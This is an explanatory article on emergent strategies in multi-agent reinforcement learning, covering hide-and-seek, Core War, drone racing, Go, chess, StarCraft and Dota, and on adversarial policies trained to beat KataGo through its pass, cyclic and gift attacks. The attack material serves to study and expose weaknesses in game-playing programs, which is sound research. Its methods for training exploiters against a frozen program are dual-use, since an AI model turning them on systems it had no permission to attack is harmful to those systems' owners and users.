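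This strategy also appears to be a compound, made up of pushing the seekers away from the food and walling them off. Pushing alone would leave the seekers free to walk back, and without it the hiders would have to wall them off wherever they were. The strategy works without any error in the physics, because the rules prevented the seekers from moving themselves during the preparation phase but let the hiders move them. The researchers didn't test the two parts separately.

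The hiders learned the strategy under three versions of a penalty for going near the outer walls. The original game applied the penalty only after the preparation phase. When the researchers removed it, the hiders learned the strategy in half the training. When the penalty applied throughout the match, learning took twice as long, and the hiders used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance.

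Two failed predictions from one project are a poor guide to how often such surprises happen. Researchers choose games with movable objects because they hope agents will use them, and a game in which nothing interesting happens is less likely to be published. Someone would have to write down predictions for a set of games before training, then report every result, to estimate a rate.

### What the later phases depended on

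With the standard settings, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the sum of the rounded figures above. At the same pace, 380 million episodes would take about four days.

The *batch size*, the amount of experience the learner processes in each round of updates, also mattered. The standard size was 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving it made little difference to the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence, but OpenAI reports that runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 did not reach it in the episodes allotted to them. They might have done so with more training, but anyone who had run only these smaller experiments would not have seen the later strategies.

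A second network, used only during training, estimated future reward and could see the whole scene, including objects hidden from the agents. When the researchers restricted this network's view, agents trained with the same amount of computation did not progress beyond using ramps.

Baker and colleagues then reduced the variety of the matches while keeping the batch size constant:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Phases reached |
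|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | none | random | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | none | random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | fixed | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that less randomisation leads to fewer phases. Much of this effect seems to come from the walls. With random walls, all six phases emerged even with one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes, so box surfing does not require teamwork. Without walls, no setting produced more than four phases. But a hider can make a shelter from two boxes and an existing wall, so removing the walls also makes shelters harder to build. The comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of less randomisation.

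A small increase in difficulty can also keep a strategy from emerging. In another version, food appeared at changing places in a central square, and the hiders could eat it only while hidden. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 15 billion time steps. At one-fifth, they needed about 45 billion. At one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. According to *AutoDIME* (2022), which used a modified quadrant environment, agents discover a skill when they happen to move an object in a useful way, and this is less likely in a larger space.

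Other groups have reproduced the earlier phases. *SRL* (2023) used the full environment and describes four phases, ending with ramp locking. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and report chasing and fort building. In *AgentGarten* (2026), shelters and ramp use emerged with one hider and one seeker, which saw the game through generated first-person images. These results make the early phases more credible, but the evidence for box surfing still comes from Baker and colleagues' runs.

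### The forerunner: contests between simulated bodies

Two years before hide-and-seek, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained pairs of simulated four-legged or humanoid agents in four contests, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The agents first earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. These rewards faded out over roughly the first 10–15% of training, and after that the reward came from the contest's result.

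The agents learned to block, duck and charge. One kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball before shooting, apparently to mislead the defender. A feint followed by a shot could be a compound strategy, but Bansal and colleagues did not compare it with the shot alone. Different random starting values often led to somewhat different behaviour, so a single run can miss some of the behaviour a game allows.

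One experiment tested whether the result-based reward was responsible for the complex behaviour. Agents that kept receiving rewards for basic skills throughout training lost to those whose basic rewards had faded out. The sumo wrestlers that kept their basic rewards learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the kickers that kept theirs carried the ball towards the goal, which a well-trained defender could easily stop.

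The choice of training opponents mattered too. Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won an average of 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against versions from the more recent half of the opponent's history won 63%.

### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer sequence of adaptations in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. A warrior can kill an opponent's process by placing a fatal instruction where that process will execute it. Human players developed strategies such as bombing, which scatters fatal instructions through the memory, and replication, where a warrior copies itself to several places.

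In this experiment a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. The search grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best one in each group. A weak but unusual warrior could therefore survive and serve as a starting point for a better one. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall, the search produced worse results, especially in later rounds.

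The first experiment used fixed opponents. For each of 294 warriors written by humans, it ran a search of 1,000 steps to find a warrior that would beat it. Of the human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one of the evolved warriors, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But training against one fixed opponent mostly produced specialists, and an average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9% of the human ones.

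In the main experiment, each new warrior had to do well against the winners of the previous rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results against 317 human warriors not used in training. The evolved warriors got better against these unfamiliar opponents over the rounds. One of the best beat 80% of the human warriors it faced.

The code stayed as varied across the 96 runs as it had been at the start, but the warriors' behaviour became more alike across runs and changed less from round to round within each run. This convergence was so weak that it was visible only when the researchers combined many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

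Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown within each run is partly a result of the design. When a warrior has to face all the earlier winners, each new winner changes the task less than the last. The convergence between runs is harder to explain this way. However, Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by a warrior's scores against the human warriors, so two warriors that won by different methods could count as similar. The result therefore does not show whether the warriors were running out of new tactics.

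Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three warriors in which each beat the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against the last ten winners produced 77% fewer of these cycles than training against only the latest one. Because the researchers varied the number of past winners that warriors trained against, this result supports the theoretical argument for keeping old opponents.

The evidence for compound strategies is weaker. One evolved warrior combined replication with bombing, both established human strategies. Kumar and colleagues chose it as an illustration and did not test whether it would have won with either part removed. They had to modify the simulator because the language model's programs exploited edge cases in it, such as numbers that grew extremely large.

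### Drone racing with and without an opponent

Drone racing can test more directly what competition contributes. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones in simulation and then raced them in the real world. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost points for crashes and rapid turning commands, and earned nothing extra for speed, overtaking or blocking.

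As a control, the researchers trained another drone with the same reward but no opponent. This drone never completed the required three laps in 50 trials on the harder of their two tracks with obstacles. The drone trained with an opponent won an average of 91% of its simulated races against the control and two other types of drone, across both tracks with and without obstacles. Its lowest win rate was 62%, against the control on the easier track without obstacles.

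The two training methods differed only in the number of drones, so the results are good evidence that competition caused the improvement. The comparison doesn't fully separate better flying from experience with traffic, because the control had never flown with another drone before the races. The researchers also trained two competing drones each time and kept the one with the higher reward, which may have given their method a small advantage.

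Researchers looked for tactics by comparing how the same drone flew against an active opponent and against one that had crashed. Its top speed was 9.9 metres per second against the active opponent. After the opponent crashed, its top speed was 8.7 metres per second and it took safer routes. In one real race, the leading drone flew wide as it approached a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

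This kind of blocking supports the claim that agents can learn tactics that nobody rewarded directly. It is weaker evidence that agents surprise their designers, because blocking is an ordinary racing tactic and the researchers hoped to see it. It also gives little support to the claim that agents find combinations of tactics, because the researchers describe it as a single manoeuvre.

The winning drone, which was trained by competition, crashed in all three real races against a drone that lost to every other opponent, twice while clearly ahead. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to opponent behaviour that the winning drone had not encountered in training. The weaker drone had not been trained to cause them.

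Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the races to four drones and included a human champion. Their reward instead consisted mainly of continuous credit for progress towards the next gate, with a penalty for flying too close to others and only a small term for race position. The overtaking they observed therefore does not show that a reward for winning is enough to produce it. Overtakes were also infrequent because all the drones flew close to the fastest possible route.

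In their experiment, four drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because each had settled on a different route. When copies of just one of these drones raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race on average. Drones that had trained against their own past versions, and sometimes against a fixed pool of 20 others, completed about 90% in the same test.

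## Go, chess and StarCraft: what strong self-play systems discovered

Baker and colleagues' agents were the first to play hide-and-seek under those rules, so only the researchers could judge whether a strategy was surprising. Go and chess have experts and long records of human games, so people can check whether a program has found something new. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of programs that learned these games, and later StarCraft, largely by playing against themselves.

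### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. Its *policy network* gives every legal move a probability, and its *value network* estimates who will win from a position.

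DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and learned from its wins and losses. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It then played games against itself, which were used to train a separate value network to predict the winner.

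During a match, AlphaGo explores many possible continuations before each move. At every position along the way, it follows the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(a)+k\,\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through this move, $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $k$ is the same for every move in the position. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

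This rule lets the search reach moves that experts would dismiss. Suppose that a position is even, that the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.9999 and another 0.0001, and that the search scores untried moves as even. The search will follow the first move about 10,000 times before it tries the second. If the second move leads to better positions, its $Q$ rises and the search returns to it, even though the policy network gave it a low probability. The number of positions a program examines before each move, its *visits*, therefore limits how far it can depart from the policy network's probabilities.

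AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with a stronger copy trained further by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that imitating people's varied choices of promising moves gave the search more kinds of move to examine, while the copy had learned to concentrate on the single best one.

### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won four. In the second game, it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times.

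That figure makes the move sound more exceptional than it was. If 200 of the 250 legal moves each have a probability of one in 10,000, a person will play one of them 2% of the time, or about three times in a game of 150 moves. Most such moves are presumably bad. Move 37 stands out because it was both unlikely and good. Because it is a single move, it is better evidence that a trained program can surprise experts than that it does so through combinations.

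In the fourth game, Lee found a weakness in AlphaGo. With his 78th move he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said at the time that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but that its evaluation did not reflect the mistake until about move 87.

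The search rule is a plausible explanation. It applies to both players' moves, so the search spends little time on any opponent's reply to which the policy network assigns a very low probability. A program can therefore miss a strong reply for the same reason that it needs a long search to find an unusual move of its own. Lee found the weakness without having practiced against this version of AlphaGo before the match. Researchers later trained attackers to look for weaknesses in KataGo, another strong Go program.

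### What AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

Because AlphaGo started with human games, some of its strategies may have come from people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed this possibility in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which starts from random moves and learns only by playing against itself. A single network produces both the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

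$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}.$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second brings the network's probabilities closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The next search starts from these improved probabilities, so a move to which the network initially gives a very low probability can become its first choice if the search tries it often enough to find that it is good. During training, DeepMind also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, so that every move had some chance of being tried.

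AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The same network without search was rated only 3,055, so much of the program's strength still came from searching ahead during play.

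AlphaGo Zero always trained on games played by its best version so far, and a new version replaced that one only after winning more than 55% of their evaluation games. This could have led to cycles, but Silver and colleagues report smooth progress without forgetting. Training against a varied collection of old opponents seems to have been unnecessary in Go, at least for reaching this level.

Silver and colleagues also recorded when *joseki*, established sequences of moves in a corner of the board, appeared during training. They show five professional joseki that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. The sequence it played most often kept changing. At 10 hours it was a weak corner move, and at 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner by playing on the third line from both edges. Professionals often play this invasion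 too, but AlphaGo Zero later played a new variation more often. Leibo and colleagues presume that the sequences it dropped were inferior.

A sequence can disappear from self-play when either side finds a better alternative to just one of its moves. A drop in its frequency therefore doesn't show that the whole sequence was bad or that a compound strategy replaced it.

Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising, although they do not report having predicted the order in which it would learn.

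### Openings and sacrifices in chess

DeepMind then generalised the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tracked how often AlphaZero played the 12 most popular human chess openings during training (each had been played more than 100,000 times in an online database). AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played each frequently. Leibo and colleagues point out that some of the openings it played most at intermediate stages of training had vanished by the later stages.

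This comparison can show that AlphaZero rediscovered human openings, but it can't show whether AlphaZero found new ones, because the list contained only openings that people already played. AlphaZero departed more clearly from human practice in shogi. It often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, from which it deviated on the first move, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

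In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In several of these games it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Silver and colleagues think that this reflects a more flexible way of evaluating positions. The Stockfish of the time described a position by a list of features, such as the material on the board and the safety of the king, and added them up:

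$$v(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ has a weight $w_i$ that people and automatic tuning set in advance. In such a sum, a feature adds the same amount regardless of the other features' values, so the formula can represent an interaction only if someone has defined a feature for it. Stockfish had some such features, including one for having both bishops. A neural network can learn other interactions without anyone defining features for them. For example, it can give a knight a low value when the knight has no good squares and a high value when the knight supports an attack.

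A sacrifice of this kind resembles a compound strategy, because giving up a piece is usually a bad move by itself and the later moves might achieve little without it. The idea was already familiar to chess players, who have used sacrifices for centuries and call a forcing sequence that includes one a "combination". AlphaZero's sacrifices surprised people because of when it made them and how late the compensation could come.

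### New combinations or better judgement?

AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet its network's highest-probability move matched the professional's in 49% of positions, or 51% for the larger version. A network that DeepMind trained to imitate human players scored 54% on the same test, but AlphaGo Zero was beating a program based on that network within its first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero may therefore have gained much of its advantage from a minority of decisions, though the agreement rate does not show how much each decision mattered.

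Some of the best-known novelties look like better judgement of known moves. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion went against conventional theory but proved sound. Professionals already knew how to invade at the 3-3 point, but doing it so early in the game was new.

Another of DeepMind's examples comes closer to a compound strategy. AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line from the edge, which most players would reject at once because stones there surround so little territory. But these stones kept two white groups apart, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence on both sides until it had a winning advantage. The second-line stones were weak by themselves and became valuable because of AlphaGo's later moves. One could test this by having a strong program play the position many times, both as it was and with White's groups connected.

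It is hard to say what counts as a component in Go, because almost every move depends on other stones. If single moves were the components, nearly any successful plan would be compound. Calling a plan compound is more informative when each component is a technique that players already know and can assess separately, such as an invasion or a sacrifice.

None of these discoveries is unanticipated in the strictest sense, because DeepMind's researchers had not listed the moves they expected. Many were new to human experts, however, which is easier to establish here than in a newly invented game because there is a record of professional play. DeepMind (2018) describes a similar mixture in chess, where AlphaZero rediscovered human ideas about openings, king safety and pawn structure and also found new ones. There is strong evidence that these systems found unexpected strategies, but only some of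 those strategies look compound, and none of the comparisons with human play measures an interaction effect.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

If the programs' advantage came from how they coordinate stones across the board, people who study the programs might start to coordinate their own stones more. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looked for this change in professional games from 1980 to 2026.

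The researchers represent a position as a network whose nodes are groups of connected stones and disputed areas. KataGo estimates who will own each intersection at the end of the game. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point many times and measure which parts of the board change ownership together. *Strategic tension* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links between the nodes. It is high when many parts of the board depend strongly on each other, so that one move can affect several of them.

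Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo may have accelerated the increase but cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first Go programs to use tree search. But those programs played no better than strong amateurs, so it is unclear why professionals would have changed their style to match them.

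Beginners' games have even higher tension scores than professional ones because beginners start many local fights and leave them unsettled, so a high score does not always mean good coordination. To distinguish unsettled fights from coordination, Cerioli and colleagues also counted captured stones and measured the distance between successive moves. On these measures, recent professionals are close to the engines and far from the beginners.

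Since 2016, professionals have tended to play slightly nearer to the last stone, further from the edge, and more often directly against the opponent's stones. A varied set of tournament programs had the highest tension of any strategic players, yet they played further from the last stone, nearer to the edge, and less often against the opponent's stones than professionals did before 2016. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that simple changes in placement are unlikely to explain the rise in tension. This fits the idea that professionals learned something about how positions in different parts of the board work together.

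Tension measures how much parts of the board depend on each other, but a player can leave several fights open without planning to combine them. The measure also relies on KataGo's evaluation of the position. Cerioli and colleagues checked it against Leela Zero, another neural-network program, but the two programs could share the same biases. The timing is only suggestive evidence that people learned from AI, because many other things about professional Go may have changed over 47 years.

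Cerioli and colleagues summarise earlier research that links exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. If many players copy the same program, an individual may play moves that are new to them while the profession becomes less varied.

### AlphaStar's league

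In StarCraft II, players build bases and armies in real time and can see only part of the map. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) notes that self-play, which had worked in backgammon and Go, was not enough to produce strong agents for this game. DeepMind therefore trained attackers to expose what self-play had missed.

AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. It then learned a best response to a mixture of opponents drawn from a *league*, a growing collection of agents and saved copies of their earlier versions (Vinyals and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Starting from human play also made the strategies in the league more varied, according to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023).

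*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describe three types of agent:

| Agent | Opponents | Purpose | Starts again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | itself and the whole league | to beat every opponent | never |
| Main exploiter | main agents | to find weaknesses in the main agents | whenever a copy joins the league |
| League exploiter | the whole league | to find weaknesses that the league shares | sometimes |

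A main exploiter has to beat only the main agents, so it produces an adversarial policy. Once it wins often enough, or has trained for a set number of steps, a copy joins the league and the main agents have to learn to beat it. The exploiter then restarts from its initial state, so it can find a different weakness instead of refining the attack it already has.

The league uses *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which matches an agent more often with opponents it has trouble beating. If the chance of a match were proportional to the opponent's win rate against the agent, an opponent that wins 60% of the time would appear six times as often as one that wins 10%. The agent spends little time on opponents it already beats, but if it forgets how to counter an old strategy, it meets that strategy more often again.

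DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player train, because their job is to expose the player's flaws rather than to become good against everyone. In ordinary self-play, the opponent is also being trained as a good all-round player, so training may not reward it for developing a narrow attack that works against only one agent.

DeepMind measured the exploiters' contribution with *ablations*, experiments that leave out part of a system to see what difference it makes. These used a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of the game's three playable races. Adding the exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Agents trained by plain self-play also achieved high ratings, but they were more likely to forget how to beat some of their earlier versions. An agent with a high average rating can therefore still have weaknesses that a specialised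 attacker would find.

In one match described in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap it had left in a defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, attributed this to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters. His explanation is plausible, because an exploiter can learn to send units through any gap that the main agent leaves open. But the example shows a defender learning a precaution against an attack with only one component, rather than an attacker finding a new combination.

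League training also depends on how well the attacking agents, or exploiters, train. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt DeepMind's league and found that giving the exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind had would take more than ten days per training period. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training continued. A main agent that beats weak exploiters may still have serious flaws.

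AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of human players, with all three races, according to Nature Asia. This is good evidence that the complete training method worked. It is weaker evidence about compound strategies, because a win rate does not show whether an exploiter succeeded with one unexpected tactic or with several that worked only together.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It learned by playing against itself, mostly its current version but also past ones. In April 2019, after the program beat the world champions, OpenAI let the public play against it online for several days. The program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

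The repeated wins are more informative than the same number of wins spread over many teams, which could come from luck or unusually good play. A team that keeps winning has probably found a weakness in the program that it can exploit again. Such a weakness has little effect on an average over thousands of opponents, because most teams play only a few games and never look for it.

These teams were adaptive attackers because they could change their approach after each defeat, although they were people rather than trained programs. Their wins show that self-play can leave exploitable gaps in a program that beats the world's best players. Testing whether the winning strategies were compound would require playing them again with one tactic removed at a time.

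## Attackers trained against strong Go programs and other fixed opponents

The teams that kept beating OpenAI Five had to look for its weaknesses by hand. Reinforcement learning can automate this search by training an attacker against a frozen copy of the program. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this method against the simulated wrestlers and penalty kickers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play and released.

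### Opponents that barely play

Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, while the victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million. They rewarded the attackers only for winning. The attackers could play against the victims without limit but had no access to their weights.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of its matches. An attacker trained as the blocker won 86%, and it never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position. An attacker trained as a goalkeeper never stood up either.

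Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner lost only because its opponent was unlike any it had met in training, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of matches in the running game and in sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour was not enough to win those games. Against the penalty kickers, however, the same two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of matches, so part of the goalkeeper's success may have required no skill.

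A second control showed that the attacker won because of how the sight of its body affected the runner, not by getting in the way. The researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value, so it could no longer see what the opponent was doing. This hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of matches instead of 47%. But the blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time.

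The results in sumo were mixed. A wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. Attackers also did poorly in a version with four-legged wrestlers.

A blocker that wins by lying down is good evidence that trained attackers find strange strategies, but it is hard to tell whether the posture works as a combination because nobody has tested its parts separately.

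*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that a victim trained against an attacker withstood that attacker but lost to a new one trained by the same method. The victim also did worse against its original, ordinary opponent.

### How to train an attacker against KataGo

Bansal and colleagues' agents were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero.

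The attacker had query access, meaning it could give KataGo's network any position and read the output but could not see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.

In ordinary self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker only on its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

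The attacker also searches differently from AlphaZero, which models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does. At each of KataGo's turns in the search, the attacker instead uses KataGo's own network to model the reply. The usual version treats KataGo as playing straight from its network without searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at every such turn, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

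An attacker with random starting weights would lose nearly every game against KataGo at full strength, so it began against an early version and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search visits. The attacker could learn even from lost games, because its network also had to predict which player would own each point of the board.

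### The pass attack

In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

When people finish a game of Go, they usually agree on which stones could not have survived and remove them. The rules KataGo used in these games leave out this step. Every stone still on the board counts, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody.

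The first attacker exploited this by securing one corner and scattering stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured these stones but passed before doing so. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker scored points for its corner, but KataGo scored none for the area containing the stray stones.

This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It has the structure of a compound strategy because the attacker needed both the pass and the stray stones. Without the pass, KataGo could go on to capture the stray stones, and it would win on points at the end of the game if those stones weren't there. Wang and colleagues did not test the parts separately, but the scoring rules make it clear that both were necessary.

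People looking at the same board would remove the stray stones and declare KataGo the winner, so the attacker's win could be called a quirk of scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules. They then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while further play might still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, and the researchers trained a new attacker.

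### The cyclic attack

The new attacker starts by placing a group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones eventually form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but it does not detect the danger. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

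With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human player, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker finished more than 100 points ahead in most of the wins listed in *Cyclic attack*, a collection of the game records.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs whom any professional would beat. Its wins over KataGo therefore do not come from general skill at Go. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture suggests that such cycles should be rare among the strongest players. This cycle does not refute the picture, because the attacker is weak overall, but it shows that even a top program can lose to a weak player that specializes in beating it.

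Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The strategy was therefore an idea that a person could understand, rather than one lucky sequence of moves. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that it had never played in training.

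Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weaknesses, because Go is too complex for perfect play, but they did not predict this one. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and they knew of nobody who had used either attack before. The attacks therefore count as new to human experts, though they did not contradict a recorded prediction.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the attack with one component removed. They built a position with a ring on a small board and showed it to their own Go program, which was also vulnerable to the attack. With 512 visits, the program gave the losing side a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone so the ring was no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The error therefore depended on the closed ring. The attacker also has to surround the ring, since it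 can't capture a group that still has liberties. This is good evidence for a compound strategy, although nobody has measured how often the attacker would win using only one of the two parts.

### Training KataGo on known attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions that occur during a cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 test games against a version of KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

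Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had received more than three times as much of this defensive training. One new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits using a method they call the gift attack, which does not involve a ring. Another won 65% at 4,096 visits using a new form of ring.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the version from May 2024, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

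These figures show how much a static evaluation can understate a program's vulnerability. A tester who ran the previous ring attack on the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits would have measured a 3% loss rate, but a new attacker of the same general kind won 75% of its games when the program used the same amount of search.

### The gift attack

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The gift attack rescues a group that has only one eye and should be lost:

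1. KataGo places a stone beside one of its own, which makes a pair that the attacker can capture. This is the gift.
2. The attacker captures the pair with a single stone.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return, but doing so would put the board back exactly as it was before the gift. The rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier position.
4. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the attacker uses its next move to complete the second eye.

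The capture pattern does little harm by itself. In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, a web page that accompanies the study, KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when nothing important depended on them. At move 263 the attacker completed an eye for an otherwise lost group, after which another offer of stones would save it. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and fell behind.

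The rule against repetition is equally necessary, because without it KataGo could recapture at once. Like the movement rule in hide-and-seek, it is a condition of the game that the attacker cannot change. The attacker controls the capture pattern and the group that is one eye short. The attacker also has to leave KataGo without serious threats elsewhere, because answering a threat would change the board, and the recapture would no longer repeat a position.

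KataGo had trained under the repetition rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids, so its mistake was not due to missing information about the rule. Tseng and colleagues can't explain why KataGo offers the stones at all, since it would gain nothing even if it could recapture. One badly misjudged move may cause the failure, and the attacker's role may be to set up a board where that move is ruinous.

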